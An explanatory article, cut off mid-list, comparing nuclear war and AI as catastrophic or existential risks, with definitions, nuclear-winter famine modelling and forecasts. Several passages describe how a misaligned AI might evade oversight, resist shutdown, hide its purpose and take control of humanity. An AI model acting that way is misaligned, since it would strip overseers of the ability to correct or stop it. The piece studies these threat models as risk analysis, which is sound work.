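# Catastrophic and existential risk: nuclear weapons, AI and whether shared recognition of a danger reduces it

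## What is the difference between a catastrophic and an existential risk?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm from which humanity could recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers use the two terms for dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Few people dispute that a large nuclear war would be at least a catastrophe. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI threatens humanity's existence.

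Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI could start a nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with information and speeding up escalation in a crisis. A safety researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills every human within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

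These claims may answer different questions. Slovic and Lin describe how a war might begin with existing weapons and software, and their warning holds whether or not that war would cause human extinction. The researcher from Anthropic assigns a probability to one particular outcome. Someone could believe both claims and still wonder which danger is worse, which is more likely, and which one governments are more prepared to guard against. The words "catastrophic" and "existential" help answer only the first of these questions, because they describe how bad an outcome would be.

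### What makes a risk existential

Most later definitions derive from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom described a risk by its scope (how many people are at risk), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability (the best current subjective estimate). Combining scope and intensity gives six categories, shown here with Bostrom's examples.

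| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Terminal" is broader than "fatal". It also covers permanent severe brain injury or life imprisonment for a person, and permanent enslavement for a people. "Endurable" outcomes can still be severe. Bostrom included a world war with conventional weapons and even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A risk is existential, and belongs in the bottom right cell, if its bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom judged that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not meet this test, though it would be terrible for the cities involved. An all-out war between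 the United States and the Soviet Union might have qualified.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, gave a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020), describing an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He deliberately left the threshold vague, requiring only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). A permanent collapse would therefore count even if some minor forms of flourishing survived, and so would a collapse that left a remote chance of recovery.

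Definitions of existential catastrophe differ on how much humanity must lose, and of what. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examined the candidates and found problems with most of them. Extinction alone is not an adequate definition, since humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only because the universe will run down. The concern must therefore be *premature* extinction. And if people's descendants evolved into a new species with minds as rich as theirs, the end of *Homo sapiens* would be no disaster.

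A more serious complaint is that extinction leaves out the cases with survivors. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic that reduces a small remaining population to subsistence, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. She adds a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to rule the whole world for good, and extreme climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. People go on living in all of these, but most of what the future might have held is gone. (Some laws nevertheless limit existential risk to extinction.)

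Ord's word "potential" raises a separate problem, because reading it as the value of the best future still possible has an implausible implication. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, though there is about a 1% chance that people overthrow it. Since a successful revolt remains possible, the best possible future is still open. On this reading, humanity has lost almost no potential, so the dictatorship is not an existential catastrophe.

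Greaves' remedy is to count expected value, which is the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe when

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

E(now) is the expected value of humanity's future before the event, E(C) is what it would be if C happened, and E(X) is what it would be if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. α is a large fraction; Greaves mentions 90% and allows that 50% would also be reasonable. Her preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent.

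Suppose, for illustration, that the future is worth 100 as things stand, 0 after extinction, and 2 under endless tyranny or endless subsistence. The dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape then has an expected value of 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3. That is a loss of 97%, which counts as existential whether α is 50% or 90%. If a nuclear war leaves survivors with an 80% chance of rebuilding everything, the expected value is about 80 and the loss about 20%, so the war is a catastrophe but not an existential one. If the chance of rebuilding is only 30%, the loss is about 69%, which is existential if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

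The boundary between catastrophic and existential risk depends partly on convention and partly on the chance that survivors would rebuild, which is unknown and has never been tested at this scale. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, write that the processes of recovery from a collapse are poorly understood, and note that some scholars think humanity could recover. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, go further and, citing earlier work, treat an irrecoverable collapse as possible but extremely improbable. If they are right, most nuclear wars would be catastrophic rather than existential.

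### Why the verdict may come late

Greaves considers a definition based only on outcomes, under which an event is existential if it actually destroys most of the value of the future. Survivors of a collapse could not be certain that it met this definition while any chance of recovery remained, though historians might be able to settle the question centuries later.

In one of Greaves' cases, a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement forms. Only the inner circle knows that the rulers have AI that makes their hold unbreakable, so the population's hope is reasonable but in vain. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened on the day of the takeover, and a later leak of the truth would only inform people of it. But if one simply updated the probabilities on the news of the leak, expected value would plunge and the leak itself would count as the catastrophe. To avoid this, Greaves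 considers only what an event would *cause*, not what it would merely reveal, a procedure philosophers call counterfactual imaging.

An existential catastrophe can also happen without looking like a disaster. Ord would count an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress as one, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, which may harm the child for life even though nobody suffers at the time.

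Measuring by expected value lets people judge on the evidence they have, without waiting to see how things turn out. The result can be awkward in hindsight. If the rebels do succeed against the odds, the takeover was still an existential catastrophe, and Greaves borrows the term "existential eucatastrophe" from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for the rescue that followed. That awkwardness seems acceptable for anyone deciding what to prevent, since they have to decide before they know the outcome.

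Bostrom made a similar argument about the first atomic bomb. Before the test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible. Bostrom still calls it an existential risk at the time, because people can act only on their best current estimate.

### Where catastrophe begins

Bostrom's "global endurable" category includes both a worldwide recession and a world war, so a definition of catastrophe needs a lower limit too. Proposed limits vary widely. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, today more than 800 million people. Grey and Segerie also use about a tenth, but they count people *affected*. Chin's *Dimensional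 Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) requires widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

Whether an event counts as a catastrophe depends on the threshold chosen. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1% to 5% of the world's population, according to the estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh collects. That exceeds the threshold of 10 million deaths but is well below a tenth of humanity. Grey and Segerie still list the pandemic among their historical examples of catastrophe.

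Willis and colleagues raise a problem with defining global catastrophes by the number of deaths. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, but writers on global catastrophe do not usually have either in mind. A numerical limit makes sense only for new and sudden events, and that condition excludes slow harms such as the continuing damage from climate change. Willis and colleagues use the limit alongside other measures and give a central place to the collapse of civilisation, by which they mean a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, generally with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of government. Such a collapse can result from a catastrophe and can also lead to extinction. For instance, the survivors might be unable to deflect an asteroid, and might still have nuclear materials or dangerous pathogens within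 reach.

Writers also use the two words inconsistently. Chin treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones, while others reserve "catastrophic" for harms that humanity could recover from, which makes the two categories exclusive. Willis and colleagues quote a paper submitted to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction that does both in one passage. It contrasts global catastrophes, from which it expects humanity to recover, with extinction events, and then counts extinction events as global catastrophes. Calling nuclear war catastrophic in Chin's sense leaves open whether it is also existential, but in the exclusive sense, used from here on, it means that people would recover.

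### Severity, probability and agreement

When people call one risk more dangerous than another, they may mean its severity (how bad the outcome would be), its probability over some period, or how widely others acknowledge it. News coverage tends to report the severity and little else. Euronews (2026) headlined its report on a Lancet study "Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says". Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), on the same study, added that the likelihood of both dangers "remains low", though either would be an apocalypse. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reports that people in the AI industry think AI "could" exterminate humanity within the decade. "May" and "could" fit a chance of one in ten as well as one in ten million. The departing Anthropic researcher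 did give a figure, which others can dispute.

Specialists also sometimes confuse a risk with the catastrophe itself. Convergence Analysis cites a paper on engineered pandemics that assumes each pandemic has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk", which presumably means a chance of causing extinction. The word "risk" already implies chance, so using it for the catastrophe makes it easy to lose track of how likely the catastrophe is.

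The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by its severity. Suppose a war has a 1% chance this century of killing half of humanity, roughly 4 billion people, and an engineered plague has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion. The expected loss is 40 million deaths from the war and 8 million from the plague. The plague is the existential risk, but the war's expected loss is five times as large. Someone who gives weight to all the generations that extinction would prevent might reverse the order, but would need an ethical argument for doing so.

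People can agree about one part of a danger and not another. Willis and colleagues describe the direct effects of nuclear weapons as well understood, but the published estimates they found for the probability of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. People therefore agree on how severe a nuclear war would be, at least up to the level of catastrophe, but not on how likely it is. With AI, they disagree about both. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that many leading technologists signed a 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, but that many research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling that might settle the disagreement.

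Agreement that a danger is real does not make it so. The worry that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere was serious, but it turned out to be unfounded. Agreement is also not enough for *shared recognition*, which requires the relevant decision-makers to believe a danger is real and to know that the others believe it too. For example, two governments might each privately fear a weapon and assume the other is indifferent.

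Setting agreement against severity gives a grid of four cells.

| | Catastrophic | Existential |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed** | A large nuclear war, for its direct destruction | The impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across |
| **Contested** | Worldwide famine after a war between India and Pakistan | Loss of control over superintelligence |

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The famine is in the contested row because teams modelling the climate after a nuclear war disagree about how much soot the fires would produce and how far it would spread. The asteroid comes closest to being an agreed existential danger. An object of about that size struck 66 million years ago and is the leading explanation for a mass extinction, but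 ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some scholars think some human populations would survive such an impact.

The grid does not include probability. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that an asteroid more than one kilometre across will hit the Earth in the coming century, and impacts by ten-kilometre asteroids are far rarer. An asteroid impact is the agreed existential danger on the list, but its low probability makes it one of the least urgent. The fact that a danger is existential is therefore not enough by itself to put it first.

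Some dangers also fit more than one category. People agree that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether civilisation would recover, and so about whether the risk is existential. Bostrom held that an all-out war counts as an existential risk unless people can be sure it would not be an existential catastrophe. The risks from nuclear weapons and AI overlap as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) argues that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks. Slovic and Lin fear a nuclear war with AI among its causes, which a government could miss if it worked on only one of the two dangers.

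### Two readings of the question

Is an agreed catastrophe less dangerous than a contested existential threat? In terms of severity, the question is whether a risk is less dangerous because people would survive it and rebuild. If the probabilities are equal, the answer is yes, almost by definition, because the expected loss is smaller. But the probabilities are seldom equal, and a tenfold difference in the odds can outweigh a doubling of the deaths, as in the example of the war and the plague.

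Whether shared recognition of a danger reduces it is a question about cause and effect. One argument is that people who recognise a danger take precautions, which make the disaster less likely. If so, a recognised danger might be safer than an unrecognised one that is equally severe, or even less severe. That depends on what governments, armies and companies do once they are afraid, which no definition can settle, and fear can also lead them to arm.

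Comparing nuclear weapons with AI will not show whether shared recognition of a danger reduces it, because the two differ in severity and age as well as in how widely people agree on the danger. People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945, while nobody has yet built a superintelligence. If nuclear weapons proved safer, the reason might be that people recognized the danger, that a nuclear war would leave survivors, or that people had decades of practice. A fair test has to hold the danger fixed and vary the recognition, for instance by comparing years when the owners of the same weapons took the danger more seriously with years when they took it less seriously.

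## Could nuclear war or AI end humanity?

To end humanity, a nuclear war would have to kill people far from any target, because blast, burns and prompt radiation reach only those near an explosion. In CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the outline of a lecture at Stanford University, the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon gives rough proportions for the deaths. Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout would. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could then kill perhaps ten times as many as the explosions, which is close to the population of the planet. The case for extinction therefore rests mainly on these indirect effects, which are also the hardest to predict. Toon notes that estimates of the deaths they would cause range from none to everyone on Earth.

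### From detonation to famine

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review for the US Congress by a National Academies committee, describes how a nuclear detonation starts fires and how they spread. The heat ignites materials kilometres away. The shock wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires, although it can also blow some flames out. With enough fuel and the right weather, separate fires merge into a firestorm, whose heat drives a strong column of air upwards. Where fuel is sparse, the fire may instead advance along a front with the wind.

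How long soot stays in the air depends largely on how high the smoke column carries it. In the troposphere, the layer of air where weather forms, rain and settling remove particles fairly quickly. Soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, which lies above the weather and has little vertical mixing. Soot also absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the particles higher. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere this way and stayed there for many months. But those fires produced at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot each, while the smallest war in the main famine study would produce 5 million tonnes.

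Once it is in the stratosphere, the soot spreads around the world and dims the sun, causing the cooling that researchers call nuclear winter. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, writes that this cooling would begin within weeks, affect both hemispheres and be greatest two or three years after the war.

Lili Xia and colleagues published a detailed estimate of the resulting famine in 2022. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites their headline figures of more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Xia's team put six amounts of soot into a climate model. They fed the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight into a model of four major crops, and the changes in the ocean into a model of fisheries. Then they calculated the calories left in each country in the second year, assuming people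 would eat all stored food in the first.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
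| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. In the last row, weapons strike the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

In the smallest war, the world's cropland cools by up to 1.5°C and the main crops yield 7% fewer calories. That would be a larger drop than any since global records began in 1961. In the largest war, cropland cools by almost 15°C and crop calories fall by about 90%. Wild sea fish cannot make up for the lost crops because they provide only a tiny share of the world's calories.

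Distance from the fighting offers little protection, since cold does the most damage to farming at high latitudes. If a war between India and Pakistan produced 27 million tonnes of soot, nuclear-armed countries such as China, Russia and the United States would lose between 30% and 86% of their calories from the main crops and sea fish. India and Pakistan would lose less than 10% to the change in climate. Speakers at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) presented models in which staple crops in the Nordic countries fail almost completely for up to five years after a major nuclear exchange.

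The headline figure of 2 billion deaths applies only to the two largest of the five simulated wars between India and Pakistan. Including direct deaths, the smallest would kill about 4% of the 6.7 billion people in the model, which is less than the 10% that some definitions of global catastrophe require. The next smallest would kill about 15%.

The scenario in the last row also falls short of extinction. More than 1.3 billion people would still have enough food at the end of the second year, or about a billion after subtracting everyone killed directly. Australia would do best because the cooling would do little harm to its wheat, or even help it. New Zealand would also escape the worst effects. Xia's team expected both countries to receive refugees.

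For all the figures in the table, the team assumed that international food trade stops and that people adapt only modestly, for instance by eating half of the grain they now feed to animals. If people ate all of that grain, wasted no food at home and shared supplies equally across the world, there would be enough food for everyone in every war except the largest. The team left out emergency foods such as seaweed, which would reduce deaths, as well as fuel and fertiliser shortages, radioactive contamination and stronger ultraviolet light, which would increase deaths.

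Jehn describes later modelling in which continued trade and rapid adaptation prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. Other studies suggest that even a smaller war would badly disrupt trade, and governments restricted exports over a far milder shortage during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008. Jehn wrote with help from ALLFED, which researches emergency foods and so has some interest in showing that they would work. But the conclusion that political obstacles would be greater than physical ones is consistent with the calculation by Xia's team about equal sharing, at least for all but the largest wars.

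### The dispute over soot

Scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling likely, while those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, have generally found it unlikely.

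The dispute goes back to the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker, because smoke from the enemy's cities would chill the attacker's own farms. Later researchers called this "self-assured destruction". Edward Teller, a physicist at Livermore, called Sagan a "propagandizer". He argued that nobody knew enough to say how a nuclear war would alter the climate, though he did not directly deny that cooling could happen.

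Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in usable weapons has biased their judgement. That is a reason to check their work, but it doesn't show the work is wrong, and Ross accepts that some of the criticism of civilian scientists is sound. Both sides have a stake in the results, since many of the civilian scientists hope theirs will discourage a first strike.

Both sides' evidence has weaknesses unrelated to motive. A Los Alamos team under Jon Reisner modelled a regional war in 2018 and predicted much less soot and milder effects. Jehn points out that outsiders cannot easily obtain the team's data and code, and so cannot reproduce the result. The more alarming findings come from a small number of researchers, many of them working with Alan Robock of Rutgers University, and critics consider their assumptions too pessimistic. Their studies also often share simulations, which makes them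 weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, reuses runs from 2021 with 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot and adds one newer simulation of the smaller war.

Much of the dispute over nuclear winter is about how well modern cities burn. In Jehn's summary, estimates range from impossible to guaranteed. Historical city fires may be a poor guide, because building materials and fire safety have changed. Nobody knows much about how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much firefighters could do after an attack. Researchers have started to estimate some of the inputs. The *COMBUST* dataset (2025), for instance, estimates how much burnable material the built environment of the mainland United States contained between 1975 and 2020. Modellers would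 need similar figures for other countries, and would still have to work out how much of the material would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

The National Academies' committee did not settle the dispute. It ran no models of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, near the start of the chain of effects, and in how societies would respond, near the end. Each step depends on the one before, so the uncertainty grows with each step. The committee recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

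The committee also proposed more realistic wars to study. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now own, and some assumed that each side would fire everything. The committee considered it more likely that each side would fire about half of its arsenal. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads and its regional war has 150, compared with 4,400 and up to 500 in the table above. If soot rose in proportion to the number of weapons, 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 million tonnes. That is less than half of the largest figure in the table, but more than the figure for any of the wars between India and Pakistan.

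Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the advice at the launch was to focus on the "realm of possible outcomes" and less on extreme cases. This is sensible for emergency planners, but the extreme cases are the ones that matter for extinction, even if they are improbable.

The United Nations is preparing its first broad study since 1988 of the effects of nuclear war, according to its *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel has 21 members. Its mandate covers subjects from the climate and radiation to public health, farming and the world economy, and its report is due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. UNODA's *Session Program* (2026) lists a week of meetings in Geneva in September 2026, but the panel has not yet published its conclusions.

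Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reports that one participant, Tomonaga, already hopes to show "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". Even Xia's team, whose estimate critics consider too gloomy, does not predict that everyone would die.

### Would anyone survive?

Two studies from RAND seem to give different answers. In 2024 Willis and colleagues wrote that nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and that "severe ecological damage could result in human extinction". In 2025 another RAND team considered a worse case than ordinary nuclear war, in which an AI gains control of all the world's more than 12,000 warheads and tries to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that some people would probably survive because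 humans are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

The two statements are compatible, since someone who put the chance of extinction after an all-out war at 1% could agree with both. The 2025 finding is more useful for judging severity, because an AI trying to kill everyone would choose targets more efficiently for that purpose than generals trying to win a war.

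Toon uses the same asteroid as a warning. It caused changes physically similar to those after a nuclear war, though more extreme, and about 75% of known species died out. The comparison doesn't show how a smaller shock would affect humans, who can store food, trade and move. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and a disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000.

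Even if people survived a nuclear war, they might never rebuild, or might end up permanently worse off. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that countries have linked their food, water, energy and financial systems closely and built them for efficiency, so even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures far from the blast and overwhelm governments just when people most needed them.

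Nuclear war could put humanity on a worse path in several ways. It might release stocks of biological weapons while destroying the laboratories and hospitals needed to defend against them. It might end the cooperation that restrains other dangerous technologies. Or it might ruin most of the world's large democracies and leave a dictatorship to develop advanced AI, which it could use to make its rule permanent. None of these outcomes requires a severe nuclear winter, so someone who accepts the Los Alamos findings on soot could still regard nuclear war as an existential risk.

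The weakness of this argument is that nobody can say how likely its later steps are. Suppose the chance of an all-out war this century is 10%, and the chance that such a war permanently ruins humanity's prospects is 5%. The indirect risk is then 0.5%, or one in 200. If the second chance is 0.05% instead, the risk falls to one in 20,000. We have little besides judgement to tell us which estimate is closer.

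Sceptics reply that people have long exaggerated the worst outcomes. Arsenals have fallen from more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500, and follow-up studies in that decade moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing. Less soot than predicted, better adaptation and surviving trade would each reduce the danger further. Multiplying such factors together can give an annual chance of extinction of less than one in a billion.

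A risk estimate that small is hard to trust, because the chance of a serious mistake in the calculation is far larger than the estimate itself. If there is one chance in ten that the true risk is at least 1 in 100,000, the overall risk is at least one in a million, whatever the model's estimate. The sceptics are still persuasive about direct extinction, because several things would have to go wrong together for a nuclear war to kill everyone, and even in the most pessimistic detailed estimate about a billion people survive.

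### How AI could end humanity or take away its control

The case that AI could end humanity rests on arguments about what systems more capable than today's might do, since there is no comparable chain of physical steps to measure. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes to a global catastrophe. In the first, people use AI to fight more destructive wars, or AI helps a crisis to escalate. In the second, AI advances fields such as biology faster than people can understand or govern the results. Both routes involve existing dangers, so the outcome is only as severe as the war or the engineered disease. In the third, which researchers link most directly to extinction, people lose control of a general AI with superhuman planning ability.

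*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains the two theses behind most accounts of the third route. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. Bostrom illustrates this with a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without malice, it would have a reason to kill people, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain material for paperclips.

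In one scenario for an AI catastrophe, developers train a very capable system whose goals differ somewhat from their own. The system works out that human oversight could stop it from reaching its goals, so it avoids that oversight. As it gains resources and influence, people lose the means to correct it. They might then die because the system alters the environment for its own purposes and is indifferent to their survival. Or they might survive but permanently lose any say in what happens.

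The two theses give reasons to think that a dangerous superintelligence is possible and that its makers need not intend any harm. They do not show how often training would produce such a system, or whether developers would notice in time. Much of the disagreement over how likely the danger is comes from these questions about engineering and institutions.

Kasirzadeh calls this the *decisive* kind of existential risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In the *accumulative* kind, many smaller disruptions from AI build up and interact, gradually weakening the systems that society depends on, until some further shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this process to the story of the frog in slowly heating water.

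People already discuss these disruptions as social or ethical problems, such as manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. For example, false content might erode trust in elections and the press while automated attacks make banks and power grids less reliable. A recession or border conflict that the society would once have survived might then bring it down. This could happen without any AI system being superintelligent or seeking power.

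The distinction bears on a long-running dispute over AI's present-day harms and its existential dangers. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, has contrasted his own worries with the researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns about present-day harms, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, present-day harms can grow into existential dangers, so people working on either have a reason to care about both.

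The hardest part of defending the accumulative hypothesis is explaining why the final collapse would be unrecoverable. Societies have recovered from revolutions, depressions and occupations, so a weakened society is not necessarily doomed. The same doubt applies to nuclear war, whose survivors might also rebuild, but an accumulative collapse would leave buildings and farmland intact. Kasirzadeh also does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, so it is difficult to tell whether a society is approaching one. An accumulative catastrophe might have no clear moment of alarm, whereas radar can detect a missile launch within minutes.

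### Could an AI kill everyone?

Vermeer's team at RAND tried to test the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Its members, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, were all sceptical. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined three means an AI might use: nuclear weapons, disease and changes to the climate.

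For the reasons already given, the team did not consider nuclear weapons a plausible extinction threat. It judged that a deliberately engineered pandemic was one, although isolated communities would be very hard to reach. Ordinary climate change, even if an AI accelerated it, would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. Deliberately releasing much more powerful greenhouse gases might leave none, but it would require secret industrial production on a huge scale.

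None of these scenarios could happen by accident. The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to win people's help and hide its purpose for long enough;
- the ability to keep going after human society had begun to collapse.

An AI that lacked any one of the four would fail in the attempt. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The team had expected to find no convincing scenario, but concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but possible.

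One organisation that works on existential risk objected that the study neglected loss of control. An AI, like a human conqueror, does not need to kill everyone to defeat them. When German bombers attacked Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. The organisation also saw no reason why a system far more intelligent than the researchers would limit itself to the three means they had thought of.

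The first part of this objection is the stronger one. The RAND team asked about extinction, so its findings are of little use for judging the risk of permanent disempowerment, which can be just as much an existential catastrophe. Two of the team's four requirements for extinction, control over physical systems and the ability to manage without people, already amount to a large part of losing control. The team listed them as obstacles but did not estimate how likely an AI is to overcome them. If loss of control is fairly likely, the physical difficulty of killing billions of people is less reassuring.

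The point about unknown methods is harder to assess. People cannot list everything a superintelligence might do, but this does not show how likely it would be to succeed. It would also still face some physical limits. For example, taking control would not create more warheads or make nuclear winter colder.

If AI caused a catastrophe, there would be more reason to fear the end of humanity than after a nuclear war. Soot from a nuclear war would clear after some years, and people on a remote island with enough food might survive until then. Isolation would protect them much less against an AI that was still pursuing its goals and could act again.

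### What forecasters expect

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of short-range predictions) estimated the same risks of catastrophe and extinction and tried to change one another's minds. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The table gives the median forecasts for the period up to 2100 and the extinction figure as a share of the catastrophe figure.

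| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
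| All causes | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |
| All causes | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one from AI, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The experts ranked AI first on both measures. In both groups' forecasts, extinction makes up a much larger share of the risk from AI than of the risk from nuclear war.

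The shares are approximate because the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction may come from different people. The figures also omit outcomes in which many people survive under permanent subjection or in permanent ruin. Including those would raise the existential risk from both sources by an unknown amount.

The forecasts are also old, especially those for AI. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the institute checked the shorter-range predictions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July of that year. Faster progress leaves people less time to learn how to control such systems, though it does not show that they will fail. It also makes the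 2022 figures for AI a poor guide to what well-informed forecasters would say now.

In a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported by ÓhÉigeartaigh, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. The question was broader than the tournament's, and experts in building AI are not necessarily experts in forecasting its effects, so the survey's results cannot simply replace the figures in the table.

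In 2024, the institute published new forecasts about nuclear war. The median expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. This threshold is far lower than a tenth of humanity and the period is much shorter, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the forecasters had become more worried since 2022.

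## How much worse is extinction than a catastrophe with survivors?

In the 2022 forecasts, extinction makes up a larger share of the danger from AI than of the danger from nuclear war. How much this should matter depends on how much worse it is for everyone to die than for nearly everyone to die. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave this question its best-known form. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare three outcomes:

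- peace;
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population;
- a nuclear war that kills everyone.

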